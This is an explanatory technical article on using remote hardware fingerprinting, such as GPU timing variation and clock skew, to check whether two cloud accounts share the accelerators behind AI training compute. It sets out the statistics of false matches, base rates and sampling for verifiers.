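# Remote hardware fingerprinting for verifying the compute used by AI training clusters

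## What remote hardware fingerprinting is meant to show

Remote hardware fingerprinting means recognising a physical machine from a distance by measuring how it behaves, such as how fast its clock drifts or how long its processor takes to fetch data from different parts of memory. The person measuring does not have to trust the name or serial number that the machine reports. The methods come from computer security. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, researchers first demonstrated the idea on the clocks of networked computers and later extended it to processors, graphics chips, memory and mobile phone sensors. Researchers in AI governance are interested because several rules on AI, in force or proposed, depend on how much computing went into a model, and that figure must be checkable.

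Suppose that a cloud provider bills two customers, account A and account B, for 10,000 AI accelerators each. A verifier (a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body) obtains both bills and wants to know whether A and B used the same 10,000 chips. The bills list a type of machine and a number of hours, so they could look the same whether the provider had 10,000 accelerators behind the two accounts or 20,000. Remote hardware fingerprinting is meant to distinguish these cases by running a program from each account to measure the chips it uses. Published tests on data-centre accelerators have been much smaller than this example. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) used 24 NVIDIA H200 chips.

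### How clouds rent out accelerators

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic used in AI, usually a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). A host is a physical server that holds several accelerators, along with general-purpose processors, storage and network links. A cluster is a group of hosts linked so that they can work on one job. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimate that the data centres behind advanced models hold tens of thousands of accelerators. One customer can rent that many. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (2025) announced a rentable machine with eight GPUs, offered in clusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs. Account A would need 1,250 of these machines.

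Providers typically install a hypervisor on each host, which is software that creates virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and controls what hardware is visible to them. A tenant, meaning a customer who rents computing, can then get an accelerator in several ways. With pass-through, the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine. An operator can also divide some NVIDIA chips into as many as seven instances, each with its own processing units and its own path through cache and memory, and give the instances to different customers. With time-slicing, which NVIDIA recommends for light to moderate AI work, virtual machines take turns using all the processing units, while each keeps a fixed share of the memory. Some tenants instead rent a "bare metal" server without the hypervisor and run all the software on it themselves, although the provider still controls the network.

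Customers rarely split chips when they train large models. Heim and colleagues assume that such work runs on infrastructure dedicated to a single tenant, so accounts A and B would most likely each use whole accelerators.

Two virtual machines can also share a host without sharing an accelerator. On NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, an operator can create virtual machines with one, two, four or eight GPUs, so A and B might be co-located on one server with four GPUs each. A measurement that identifies the host, such as one of its clock, would then produce a match even though the two accounts share no accelerator.

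### What the tenant, the operator and the verifier can see

A tenant knows what the provider discloses and what its own programs can measure. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a tenant who receives a model name, a region and a price. The tenant can run programs on the GPU and time the network path to it, but cannot read serial numbers, the state of the chip's built-in software or the performance counters reserved for the operator. In a sample readout that NVIDIA publishes from inside a virtual machine, the entries for the GPU's serial number, the chassis serial number and the host's identity are all "N/A". The readout does contain a long identifier for the GPU, but a tenant inside the virtual machine has little means of tying it to a particular physical chip.

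The operator, whoever physically controls the hardware, sees far more. Its management software has to track which customer is using which machine, at least for billing. Heim and colleagues found that providers already record hardware configurations, hours of use, power consumption and network traffic, and that some also record how busy each accelerator is. Customers' code and data are normally off limits to providers, but an ordinary cloud provider could still answer the question about A and B by checking its records.

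Fingerprinting is therefore worth doing only when the verifier cannot get the operator's records or does not believe them. Many AI developers run their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues warn that the provider side of such a company may have reason to collude with the developer side against the regulator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them had relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check. He also notes that each provider's billing data cover only its own services. If A rents from one company and B from a reseller of that company's chips, the overlap may not appear in either firm's records.

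An outside verifier starts with reports and bills. It can also rent an account itself, or require A and B to run a measuring program and send back the results. Either way, it sees roughly what a tenant sees, through hardware and software that the operator controls.

### Sharing at once, sharing in turn, and no sharing

To estimate how much computing a customer could have done, Heim and colleagues multiply the hardware by the time. In symbols,

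C = N × P × t × u,

where N is the number of accelerators, P the peak number of operations per second of each, t the time for which the customer has them, and u the fraction of the peak that the work achieves. The bills supply N and t for each account. They do not supply N for the two accounts together, and this is the gap that chip identity would fill.

Let each account have its 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, which makes 21.6 million accelerator-hours per account. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. At that rate, one account's share comes to about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. What the verifier should conclude about the pair depends on which of these situations holds:

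| Situation | Physical accelerators | Accelerator-hours on the two bills | Accelerator-hours that existed | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent sharing: A and B use the same chips during the same 90 days | 10,000 | 43.2 million | 21.6 million | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Successive sharing: A has the chips for 90 days, then B has them for 90 | 10,000 | 43.2 million | 43.2 million, over 180 days | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
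| No sharing: A and B use different chips during the same 90 days | 20,000 | 43.2 million | 43.2 million, over 90 days | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

If two accounts share accelerators concurrently, a verifier who adds up their bills counts each shared chip twice. Accounts that take turns on a chip, or hold separate partitions of it, cannot together get more work out of it than one account using the whole chip. If the provider sold A and B each whole accelerators for the same period, however, no chip should appear in both accounts. A match would mean that the operator had sold the same hardware twice or that the measurement was wrong.

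In successive sharing, accounts A and B use the same chips one after the other. Their combined compute total is still correct, but it doesn't imply a cluster of 20,000 chips. Successive sharing matters to a verifier mainly because B could continue training a model that A had partly trained. This is one form of compute structuring, which means splitting a training run so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. But clouds also routinely reassign chips from one customer to another, so A and B may be unconnected.

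If the accounts share no chips, the verifier can add their bills, and the combined hardware works twice as fast as either set alone. The accounts could still be working together, because two sets of 10,000 chips can train one model over a network, and comparing the chips would not reveal it. The accounts may also overlap partially, with A and B sharing, say, 3,000 chips.

### What counts as a fingerprint

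A hardware fingerprint is a measurement that distinguishes one physical device from others of the same model. Using it requires comparing two measurements. Tee and Happel propose enrolment, in which the authorities measure every chip before it is sold, keep the results, and repeat the measurement later to check whether it is the same chip. The verifier of A and B could do without this register by comparing the measurements from one account directly with those from the other. It would learn whether the chips were the same, but not which chips they were or who bought them.

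A fingerprint differs from a reported serial number, which is text that whoever controls the software can withhold or change. It also differs from an identity based on a cryptographic key. Some accelerators hold a secret key and can sign statements about themselves with it, a procedure known as attestation. A valid signature shows that the signer has the key. Alpay and Alpay consider attestation the stronger method where the hardware offers it, but many rented chips do not, and it requires trust in the manufacturer's system of keys.

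A hardware fingerprint is most easily confused with a model signature, which shows only what model of chip is in use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a model signature built from the small numerical errors that accumulate when a GPU calculates with limited precision. The pattern of errors differs between GPU models but is the same for every GPU of a given model. If accounts A and B each rented H200s, this type of signature would match across 20,000 different chips.

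Some test results don't show whether a method can tell apart chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy from their memory timings, but the GPUs were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They acknowledge that such a pair cannot show that their method separates chips of one model, and they rely on earlier research for that claim. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports measurements from two GPUs of the same model. A classifier did tell these apart, but two chips are a very small sample.

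Finally, workload classification identifies what kind of computation a chip is running. A provider can often distinguish training from other work by patterns in power use, network traffic and processor activity. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model, though under easier conditions than those in a commercial data centre. If a training job moves to different accelerators of the same type, the classification should stay the same while the fingerprints change. The verifier therefore needs both kinds of evidence, and a way to connect them, to say that particular chips trained a particular AI model.

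### Why two chips of one design differ

Chips made to the same design differ slightly because wire dimensions and transistor properties vary across a silicon wafer and between wafers. A signal may therefore take a little longer to travel a given route on one chip than the same route on another. Engineers leave enough margin for every chip to give correct results anyway, so the difference goes unnoticed in ordinary use, but a program can reveal it by timing the same operation many thousands of times. The quartz crystals that drive server clocks vary in a similar way, though a crystal on the server's main board identifies the host and not the accelerators inside it.

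Manufacturers add another difference on purpose. A large GPU contains many copies of the same processing block, which NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor, and the maker can still sell a chip with a flaw in one block by switching that block off. The design behind the L40 has 144 blocks, of which 142 are active in the finished product. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* identifies the pattern of disabled blocks, combined with manufacturing variation, as the most likely cause of the difference between its two chips. In the case of A and B, the pattern alone could not distinguish every chip. There are 10,296 ways to choose two blocks out of 144, and fewer if the maker switches them off in fixed groups, so some of the 20,000 L40s would share a pattern and could be told apart only by manufacturing variation.

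*SoK* points out that a software update cannot remove the differences, because they are physical. Measurements may still vary, because heat, age and other work on the chip may shift the timings, and a hypervisor can interfere with the clocks a tenant reads. Tee and Happel say no one has yet established whether their fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and changes of temperature.

### Why governance researchers want to identify chips

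*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) sets out the research agenda to which remote hardware fingerprinting belongs, motivated partly by export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, but smugglers evade the restrictions without much difficulty, and when the paper appeared, nobody could reliably establish where a chip was or who owned it once it had left the country. A chip with an identity that is hard to fake would be easier to trace. The paper mentions two candidates for such an identity, an identifier engraved during manufacture and a physical unclonable function, which is an added component whose responses depend on random variation in how it was made. It leaves open how secure and feasible either would be, and how much it would reduce usability and performance. Fingerprinting also aims to identify chips, but it uses variation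 already present in them, so it could in principle work on chips already in service.

Their other interest is closer to accounts A and B. Developers may want to prove which chips trained a model and for how long, and cloud providers may want to show that nobody used their hardware for an unreported large training run. Reuel and colleagues ask whether trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can sign statements about what happens inside them, can be used to confirm the identity of a specific chip. They also ask how to verify the use of compute without such environments, and how to keep the overhead of verification low enough for large clusters.

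A fingerprint would address only part of this. It could help show which chips were present at the moment of measurement. To show how long they were present, the verifier would have to measure repeatedly, and a chip could do other work between checks. The time needed for repeated checks may be tolerable, since the program that Tee and Happel wrote takes about 2.9 seconds to run and a cluster could run it on all its accelerators in parallel.

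Reuel and colleagues also caution that tools for verifying compute could be used for far-reaching surveillance of it, and suggest designs that share data only when the owner volunteers it. This safeguard is hard to apply to fingerprinting. An owner can decline to sign a statement with a key, but if the timings do identify a chip, any tenant allowed to run a program on it could record them without asking the owner.

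## How a match is judged, for one chip and for a whole cluster

Two measurements of the same chip never agree exactly, because timings contain noise. A verifier comparing accounts A and B therefore needs a rule for how much two fingerprints can differ before it concludes that they came from different chips. Biometrics researchers have tested such rules on a far larger scale than anyone has on chips, so most of the definitions here come from biometrics.

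### Distance, threshold and two kinds of error

A fingerprint is typically a list of numbers, such as the times that different parts of a chip took to complete a fixed task. To compare two fingerprints, the verifier calculates a single distance between the lists. Tee and Happel subtract one list from the other entry by entry and add up the sizes of the differences, so the distance between (10, 12, 15) and (11, 12, 13) is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The verifier declares a match if the distance is at or below a chosen threshold.

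A false match attributes measurements of two different chips to the same chip, and a false non-match attributes two measurements of one chip to different chips. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (Durbet, Lafourcade and colleagues, 2024) estimates the false match rate by comparing many pairs known to be different and dividing the number of false matches by the number of comparisons. Comparing repeat measurements of the same device gives the false non-match rate in the same way. A looser threshold produces fewer false non-matches but more false matches.

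In iris recognition, a stricter threshold can cut false matches by a factor of 10,000 or more without even doubling the false non-matches, according to Daugman (2023) in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*. An iris code is a string of 2,048 bits, and the distance between two codes is the fraction of bits that differ. The paper reports tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on pairs of different eyes. When up to 36% of the bits could differ, one comparison in 25,000 gave a false match. The rate fell to one in 3.4 million at 33% and one in 2 billion at 30%. Chip timings may have a much less favourable trade-off between false matches and false non-matches.

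A verifier can set the threshold by measuring each known device repeatedly and seeing how far its measurements scatter. *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope* (2026), which identifies radio transmitters by flaws in their signals, sets the threshold at a percentile of those distances. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of genuine repeat measurements should fail. But this controls only the false non-match rate. The verifier has to measure the false match rate separately, because it depends on how close other devices' measurements lie.

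### Why identification accuracy is not enough

In closed-set identification, an experimenter enrols N devices, measures one of them again, and asks which of the N is the closest match. In open-set identification, the device may not be enrolled, so "none of these" must be a possible answer. *Found a good match* (2018), a study of iris searches, points out that a closed-set test has a false positive rate of zero for unenrolled people by definition, because none take part.

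Whether A and B share chips is an open-set question, because A's chips may not be among those enrolled from B. If the verifier enrolled all of B's 10,000 chips and assigned each of A's 10,000 chips to its nearest neighbour among them, it would report 10,000 matches even if the accounts shared no chips. Tee and Happel's success rate of 98.8% to 100% among 24 GPUs comes from nearest-neighbour matching, so it cannot show how often two different chips would be mistaken for the same one.

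Closed-set accuracy also depends on the length of the list. Friedman (2019), in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, found that it falls steadily with the logarithm of the number enrolled, while error rates for one-to-one comparisons stay stable. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, fingerprinted graphics chips through a web browser. Among ten identical laboratory computers, their method identified the right one 93% of the time. Among roughly 2,000 volunteers' devices, with ten earlier collections from each for comparison, it was right 9% of the time, which is still far better than guessing. The volunteers' machines were also busy and outside the researchers' control, so the length of the list wasn't the only difference between the two tests.

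*Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) tests a radio fingerprinting system on both identifying known transmitters and rejecting unknown ones. In one trial, the system identified known transmitters with 90.9% accuracy and wrongly accepted 4.7% of unknown ones, at a threshold that accepted 90% of known ones. With a different and smaller set of known transmitters, accuracy rose to 93.6%, but the system wrongly accepted 13.9% of unknown ones. Choosing between the two setups by closed-set accuracy alone would therefore favor the one with about three times the rate of false matches.

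### One hundred million pairs

Comparing every chip in A with every chip in B takes 10,000 × 10,000 = 10<sup>8</sup> comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, the verifier should expect about 100 false matches. If the accounts share no chips, those are the only matches it should find. If they share all their chips, it should also find 10,000 true matches, minus the few missed because of false non-matches. An overlap of 3,000 chips would give about 3,100 matches in total. These totals are far enough apart that the verifier is unlikely to confuse them.

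A single match is much weaker evidence. Suppose the verifier expects one pair of accounts in a hundred to share hardware, then measures one chip from each of two accounts and finds a match. Even if the accounts share all their hardware, two chips picked at random are the same chip only once in 10,000 tries. The probability of a true match was therefore 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. This equals the false match rate, so the match is as likely to be false as true. When the starting probability, which statisticians call the base rate, is low, many matches can be false even if the test seems very accurate.

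The total number of matches can be informative even when the fingerprint is much less distinctive. If A and B rented L40s, the verifier could use only the pattern of disabled processing blocks, which has at most 10,296 possible values. Two different chips would match with a probability of at least 1 in 10,296. Separate fleets would produce about 9,700 false matches, and identical fleets would produce about as many, plus 10,000 true matches. Because about half the matches between identical fleets would be false, the verifier could not accuse the operator of renting out any particular chip twice. But if the patterns are random and equally common, the count for separate fleets should vary by only about 100, so nearly 20,000 matches would be overwhelming evidence of sharing.

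Statistical theory supports the idea that detecting a shared population is easier than pairing off its members. K and Nazer (2022), in *Detecting Correlated Gaussian Databases*, consider two unlabelled tables, each with n rows of d measurements. Either the tables are independent, or every row in one corresponds to an unknown row in the other, with correlation ρ between the paired measurements. Their test multiplies every row of one table by every row of the other, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss is at most

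2 exp(−dρ²/60),

which does not depend on n. Elimelech and Huleihel (2023), in *Phase Transitions in the Detection of Correlated Databases*, put the barrier for detection at a ρ² of around 1/d. Pairing the rows correctly needs a ρ² of around (log n)/d when d is large compared with log n. For 10,000 chips log n is about 9, so the verifier could detect sharing from considerably noisier measurements than it would need to match the chips one by one.

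K and Nazer's test would be risky for real chips, though. Adding up the products of all pairs of rows is the same as multiplying the two column totals, so the test in effect compares the average chip in A with the average chip in B. Two separate fleets from one factory batch could have very similar averages. Elimelech and Huleihel also analyse a test that counts the pairs above a similarity threshold and classifies the tables as related if the count reaches half the number expected from true pairs. With a 5% false non-match rate, the cut-off for A and B would be 4,750 matches.

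### Measuring a sample of each account

The verifier may not be able to measure all 20,000 chips. Suppose it picks s chips at random from each account and both accounts use the same N chips. Each chip in the first sample has a chance of s/N of being in the second, so about s²/N chips appear in both, and the chance that none does is roughly e<sup>−s²/N</sup>. For N = 10,000 and a false match rate of one in a million:

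| Chips sampled from each account | Comparisons | Shared chips expected in both samples | Chance of no shared chip | False matches expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.01 |
| 300 | 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | negligible | 1 |

A sample of 300 chips from each account, 3% of the fleet, is therefore enough to detect full sharing with a good fingerprint. Full sharing would produce nine matches, compared with 0.09 expected by chance, which is strong evidence even against a base rate of one in a hundred. With the L40 block patterns, the same sample would be nearly useless, because about nine false matches would appear whether or not the accounts shared chips, and nine more true matches would not stand out clearly from ordinary variation.

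Partial sharing is harder to detect. If the accounts have k chips in common, the expected number of chips in both samples falls to k(s/N)². For k = 3,000 and s = 300, that is 2.7 chips, with a 7% chance of none. False non-matches further reduce the number of matches found. If half of all repeat measurements failed to match, the nine matches expected under full sharing would become 4.5, and the verifier would find none about 1% of the time.

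The calculation also assumes that the verifier draws chips one at a time, but a rented machine usually comes with eight. Measuring all eight GPUs on 38 machines yields 304 chips from each account, about as many as in the second row of the table. The expected number of shared chips is still about nine, but they are now shared eight at a time. With only 1,250 machines in the cluster, there is about a 30% chance that the two samples have no machine in common. Measuring one GPU on each of 300 machines avoids the problem. The verifier must also make the random choice itself, because an operator who picked the machines could show it one half of the cluster for A and the other half for B.

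### How much information a fingerprint needs

Giving each of N devices a distinct label takes at least log<sub>2</sub> N bits, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 chips and 14.3 for 20,000. That minimum is enough only if someone assigns the labels so that no two are alike. Labels that come from manufacturing variation are random, so different chips can have the same one. The L40 block patterns hold up to 13.3 bits, the minimum for 10,000 chips, but still produce thousands of false matches.

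Daugman works out the required false match rate by analogy with the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. N devices form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a false match among them becomes more likely than not once N reaches about √(1.386 / false match rate). This happens with 1,177 devices at a rate of one in a million, and with about 37,000 at one in a billion. To keep a false match less likely than not among 20,000 chips, the rate has to be below about 3.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, which is equivalent to 28 bits, or roughly twice log<sub>2</sub> N.

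Counting the raw bits in a fingerprint overstates how much information it holds. Neighbouring bits in an iris code tend to agree, so its 2,048 bits carry only about as much information as 245 independent coin tosses. Tolerating noise removes most of what remains. If 30% of the bits may differ in a match, Daugman predicts one false match in 1.1 billion comparisons, which is equivalent to 30 bits. Thousands of timings in a GPU fingerprint could also carry less information than the same number of independent measurements, because timings from one chip are all affected by its clock speed and temperature.

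In principle, detecting a shared cluster takes fewer bits than identifying every chip in it, but nobody could rely on this in practice because the verifier would need to know the false match rate almost perfectly. At a false match rate of 1%, which takes less than 7 bits, two fleets with no chip in common would produce a million matches, varying by about 1,000 if errors were independent. Full sharing would add about 9,900 matches, ten times that variation. But if the true rate were 1.01%, two separate fleets would produce about 10,000 extra false matches and look fully shared.

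### When chips resemble their neighbours

Every calculation so far has used the same false match rate for all pairs, and the estimates of how much the counts vary have also assumed that errors are independent. But chips from one production batch may be more alike than chips picked at random from a whole product line. Chips in one rack or on one cooling loop also run at similar temperatures, which may shift their timings in the same direction.

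Dependence between errors makes the number of false matches more variable, because one chip with very ordinary timings can match dozens of others, but it does not by itself change the average. Elimelech and Huleihel's counting test can tolerate much of this variation because they limit its false alarms with Markov's inequality, which holds whether or not the errors are independent. If a count averages 100, it can reach 4,750 at most 100/4,750, or 2.1%, of the time. The verifier can also check how many matches each chip has. A shared chip should match one chip in the other account, whereas a chip that only has ordinary timings will tend to match several.

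A false match rate that is wrong for the chips being compared does far more damage. Suppose tests on chips from many batches gave a rate of one in a million, but the rate within a single batch is one in 10,000. If the operator filled two separate clusters from a single batch, the comparison would produce about 10,000 false matches, as many as the true matches it would produce if the clusters shared all their chips.

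Some evidence shows that devices of the same model resemble each other in this way, but there is much less evidence about devices from the same batch. *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (2020) found that its method never confused sensors of different models but did confuse sensors of the same model. In their volunteers' data, Laor and colleagues found smaller distances between devices with the same type of GPU than between devices with different types. The best evidence against a severe batch effect comes from their laboratory tests on sets of desktop computers, each set bought in a single order and kept in one temperature-controlled room. The method still told the computers apart with 93% accuracy among ten of one type and 64% among 23 of another. These were closed-set tests on consumer hardware, so they do not provide the false match rate that a verifier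 would need.

Small experiments cannot supply it either. The British edition of the international biometric testing standard (BSI, 2006) gives a "rule of 3". If n independent comparisons produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. Twenty-four GPUs form 276 pairs, so even a perfect result would only show a false match rate below about 1.1%. At that rate, A and B could produce a million false matches.

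The verifier can get a better estimate from account A's own chips, which probably came in the same deliveries and sit in the same building. The 10,000 chips form about 50 million pairs, and each pair should be two different chips. At a false match rate of one in a million, these pairs should yield about 50 false matches. That would satisfy the standard's "rule of 30", under which 30 observed errors place the true rate within about 30% of the measured one, again assuming independent comparisons. If the verifier found 5,000 false matches instead, it would know that chips in this cluster resemble each other too closely for the ordinary calculation.

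This check fails if some of A's supposedly different chips are the same chip under two names. Daugman describes the same problem in biometric databases, where people who had enrolled twice created false matches that changing the threshold could not remove. NIST avoided it by comparing two populations from places far apart. A verifier that compared chips from different countries could be more confident that no chip appeared twice, but might no longer be able to measure how similar the chips within one delivery are.

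False non-matches can be correlated too, and the verifier may then miss a shared cluster. When Laor and colleagues restarted one set of computers, accuracy fell to 50.3%, and a browser update cut it from about 90% to about 60%. If the operator updated its software after the verifier had measured A but before it measured B, most fingerprints could shift at once, and two accounts using the same 10,000 chips might show hardly any matches. Alternating between measurements of A and B within a few hours, with the same software, would reduce this risk. The verifier should also remeasure some of A's chips at the end. If they no longer match their own earlier fingerprints, a low count of matches between A and B is weak evidence that the accounts use different chips.

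## Clock skew as a fingerprint

The oldest hardware fingerprint is the rate at which a computer's clock gains or loses time. Anyone who exchanges ordinary network packets with a machine may be able to measure this rate without installing software on it or asking its owner. That would suit a verifier comparing accounts A and B. But the clock is part of the host, not the accelerators, and many computers' clocks drift at nearly the same rate.

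### Why quartz clocks disagree

A computer keeps time by counting the vibrations of a small quartz crystal. A voltage makes the crystal flex, and a circuit keeps it vibrating. The frequency depends on the crystal's dimensions and the angle at which it was cut, and no two crystals are exactly alike. A crystal designed to vibrate 25 million times a second might vibrate 25,000,500 times, and a clock that counts every 25 million vibrations as a second would then gain 20 microseconds per second.

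The offset of a clock is the difference between its reading and the true time. Its skew is the rate at which the offset changes. If the skew s stays constant, then after a time t

offset(t) = offset(0) + s × t.

Skew is usually given in parts per million (ppm), and 1 ppm is one microsecond per second, or 86.4 milliseconds a day. The clock in the example has a skew of 20 ppm, so it would gain 1.7 seconds a day. A verifier can measure skew against any steady reference clock, even one set to the wrong time. But if it used different references for accounts A and B, any difference between the references would look like a difference between the hosts.

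### Reading a clock through the network

In *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting*, Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005) showed how to measure clock skew remotely. They mainly used the timestamps that many operating systems add to packets sent over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. Each timestamp is a reading of a clock on the sending machine, and an observer can collect these readings from passing traffic without sending anything. Kohno and colleagues also used a type of network message that requests a machine's system time, but many firewalls block such requests.

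Packet i carries a timestamp T<sub>i</sub> from the sender's clock, which is designed to tick H times a second, and arrives at time t<sub>i</sub> on the verifier's clock. Since the first packet, the verifier's clock has advanced by x<sub>i</sub> = t<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>1</sub> and the sender's by w<sub>i</sub> = (T<sub>i</sub> − T<sub>1</sub>)/H. The difference, y<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>, is the observed offset. The verifier plots y against x, and the slope of the points is the skew. If the sender's clock runs 50 ppm faster than the verifier's, the offset grows by 180 milliseconds in an hour.

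In practice the points form a band. *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services* (Zander and Murdoch, 2008) names two main sources of noise, variable network delay and the rounding of timestamps to whole ticks. If a packet takes 5 milliseconds longer than usual to arrive, the verifier's clock advances by an extra 5 milliseconds, so the packet's point lies 5 milliseconds too low. Rounding down to the last tick also lowers the point, by up to 10 milliseconds for a clock that ticks 100 times a second.

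Because both errors push points downward, Kohno and colleagues fit a line along the top of the band instead of through its middle. They look for a slope α and an intercept β such that

αx<sub>i</sub> + β ≥ y<sub>i</sub> for every packet,

and among all such lines they take the one with the smallest average vertical distance to the points. The slope α is the estimated skew. The line rests on the few packets that left just after a tick and met little delay, so a burst of congestion has much less effect on it than on an ordinary regression line.

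The accuracy depends mostly on how long the verifier keeps measuring. Polčák and Franková (2015), in *Clock-Skew-Based Computer Identification*, consider two packets that touch the line. If they are Δt apart and their delays differ by Δε, the error in the skew is

Δε/Δt.

If the delays of two packets sent 100 seconds apart differ by 0.1 milliseconds, the skew estimate is off by 1 ppm. Over 1,000 seconds, the same difference causes an error of 0.1 ppm. Extra packets help only by making it more likely that some arrive with very little delay.

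Polčák and Franková tested this in 24,071 runs on laboratory computers, recording how long each estimate took to settle within 1 ppm of its final value. With TCP timestamps, 97.3% of runs settled within a minute. When a Python program read the clock and sent the readings instead, 2.8% settled within a minute and 95.1% within six. These estimates took longer because the delay between reading the clock and sending the packet varied. A verifier running its measuring program inside a rented machine would probably face similar delays, but six minutes per host is a small burden.

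### How many computers a skew can separate

The most relevant of Kohno and colleagues' experiments measured 69 apparently identical desktop computers in a university laboratory for 38 days. It is relevant because A and B would also be renting hosts of one type, so differences between models would not help the verifier. Skews estimated over 24-hour periods ranged from −5.9 to 49.3 ppm. The highest and lowest daily estimates for a single machine differed by 0.71 ppm on average and by 5.32 ppm at most. The researchers could easily tell some machines apart but could not distinguish others.

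Distance and type of connection made little difference to the estimated skew. Estimates for one laptop, measured from homes, offices and a public library on both coasts of North America over wired, wireless and dial-up links, all fell within 0.67 ppm of each other. When several computers in North America, Europe and Asia measured the same machine at once, their estimates agreed to within 0.56 ppm, except for those from one computer in India with a round trip of over 300 milliseconds.

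The choice of clock matters more, because one computer can have several clocks with different skews. On a test machine running the FreeBSD operating system, the clock behind the TCP timestamps had a skew of about 68 ppm and the system clock about 80 ppm. A verifier that read one clock through account A and the other through account B would wrongly conclude that the accounts were on two different machines.

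Suppose skews in a data centre are spread evenly over 100 ppm and the verifier can resolve 1 ppm. The verifier could then distinguish 100 classes. With ten thousand servers, each class would contain about 100 that the verifier could not tell apart. Measured skews do not give a higher number of classes. Kohno and colleagues analysed two hours of traffic on an internet backbone and concluded that a passive observer could learn at least six bits about a device, equivalent to 64 equally common classes. *Hot or Not* (Murdoch, 2006) puts their result at four to six bits, or 16 to 64 classes. Better line fitting has not obviously improved the resolution. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* (Polčák and Franková, 2014) reports that a later method using linear regression still had an error of about 1 ppm in either direction.

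Accounts A and B would each occupy 1,250 hosts, giving about 1.56 million pairs to compare. If one pair in 100 matches by chance, two separate clusters would produce about 15,600 false matches. If both accounts were on the same hosts, there would be nearly as many false matches, plus 1,250 true ones. The verifier could not rely on the extra matches, because the false match rate is so high that a slight error in estimating it would explain them.

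It could do somewhat better by counting the hosts in each 1 ppm class, which would average 12 or 13. The two counts for a class should be close if the accounts used the same hosts, but would typically differ by about five if they used separate clusters. Errors of around 1 ppm would move many hosts into a neighbouring class, however, making the two cases harder to tell apart.

Skew is better at showing that two machines are different than that they are the same. If a host in A runs 12 ppm fast and one in B runs 40 ppm fast, and the verifier measured the same kind of clock in both, they are very unlikely to be the same host unless something has altered the clocks. Kohno and colleagues expected that, in forensics, their method would be most useful for arguing that a device was not involved in an event.

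Clock skew can also strengthen another weak clue, the time since a machine last restarted. In a further experiment, they tried to match machines in two traffic recordings made eight days apart, after disguising the network addresses in the first. They first paired machines whose time since last restart had grown by eight days, give or take five minutes. This gave 4,613 pairs, of which 57.7% were correct. They then used skew to refine the restart times and removed pairs whose skews differed by more than 3 ppm. Of the 2,170 pairs left, 87.7% were correct, but the number of correct pairs fell from 2,660 to 1,902.

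### Heat and load

The frequency of a quartz crystal changes with temperature. In the cut common in PCs, it follows a cubic curve that is almost straight over the few degrees by which an indoor computer's temperature normally varies. Murdoch used this effect to attack Tor, a network that hides the location of servers. A server under heavy load warms up, which changes its clock's speed, and someone who suspects a particular machine can look for the change in its timestamps.

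He tested the idea on a private Tor network. One computer alternated between repeatedly downloading a 10-megabyte file from the hidden server for two hours and leaving the server idle for two hours. Another computer requested timestamps directly from the server every one to two seconds. The load warmed the server by 1 to 1.5 °C. On the two machines whose results he plots, the skew varied over a range of about 0.3 ppm and visibly followed the temperature. One of the clocks sped up when warm, the opposite of what he had expected, so a verifier cannot apply one temperature correction to every host.

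A 0.3 ppm shift would not affect a comparison that resolves only 1 ppm. But Murdoch's machines were desktop PCs, and a server with eight accelerators gives off far more heat. If the verifier measured A while its hosts were idle and B during a training run, the same host might give noticeably different skews. Temperature also affects the verifier's own clock. When Murdoch varied the load on the measuring computer, its temperature changed by about 5 °C, and the apparent skew of a distant machine, measured over a noisier transatlantic link, varied by about 3 ppm.

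The verifier could also use the effect of heat by running a heavy program in account A in a random pattern of work and rest, then checking whether a clock in account B speeds up and slows down in the same pattern. Murdoch estimates that load can carry 2 to 8 bits an hour this way, and that the probability of a false match after n bits is 2<sup>−n</sup>. Twenty bits would take 2.5 to 10 hours and reduce the chance of a coincidence to about one in a million, far better than comparing two skews.

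Heat also travels between machines. Murdoch cites an earlier experiment in which extra load on one rack-mounted computer warmed its neighbour by 3 °C. A pattern that appears in B might therefore show only that B's host is next to A's. A training job in B would also heat the host on its own schedule, and the verifier would have to separate that heating from the pattern it is looking for.

### What synchronisation leaves

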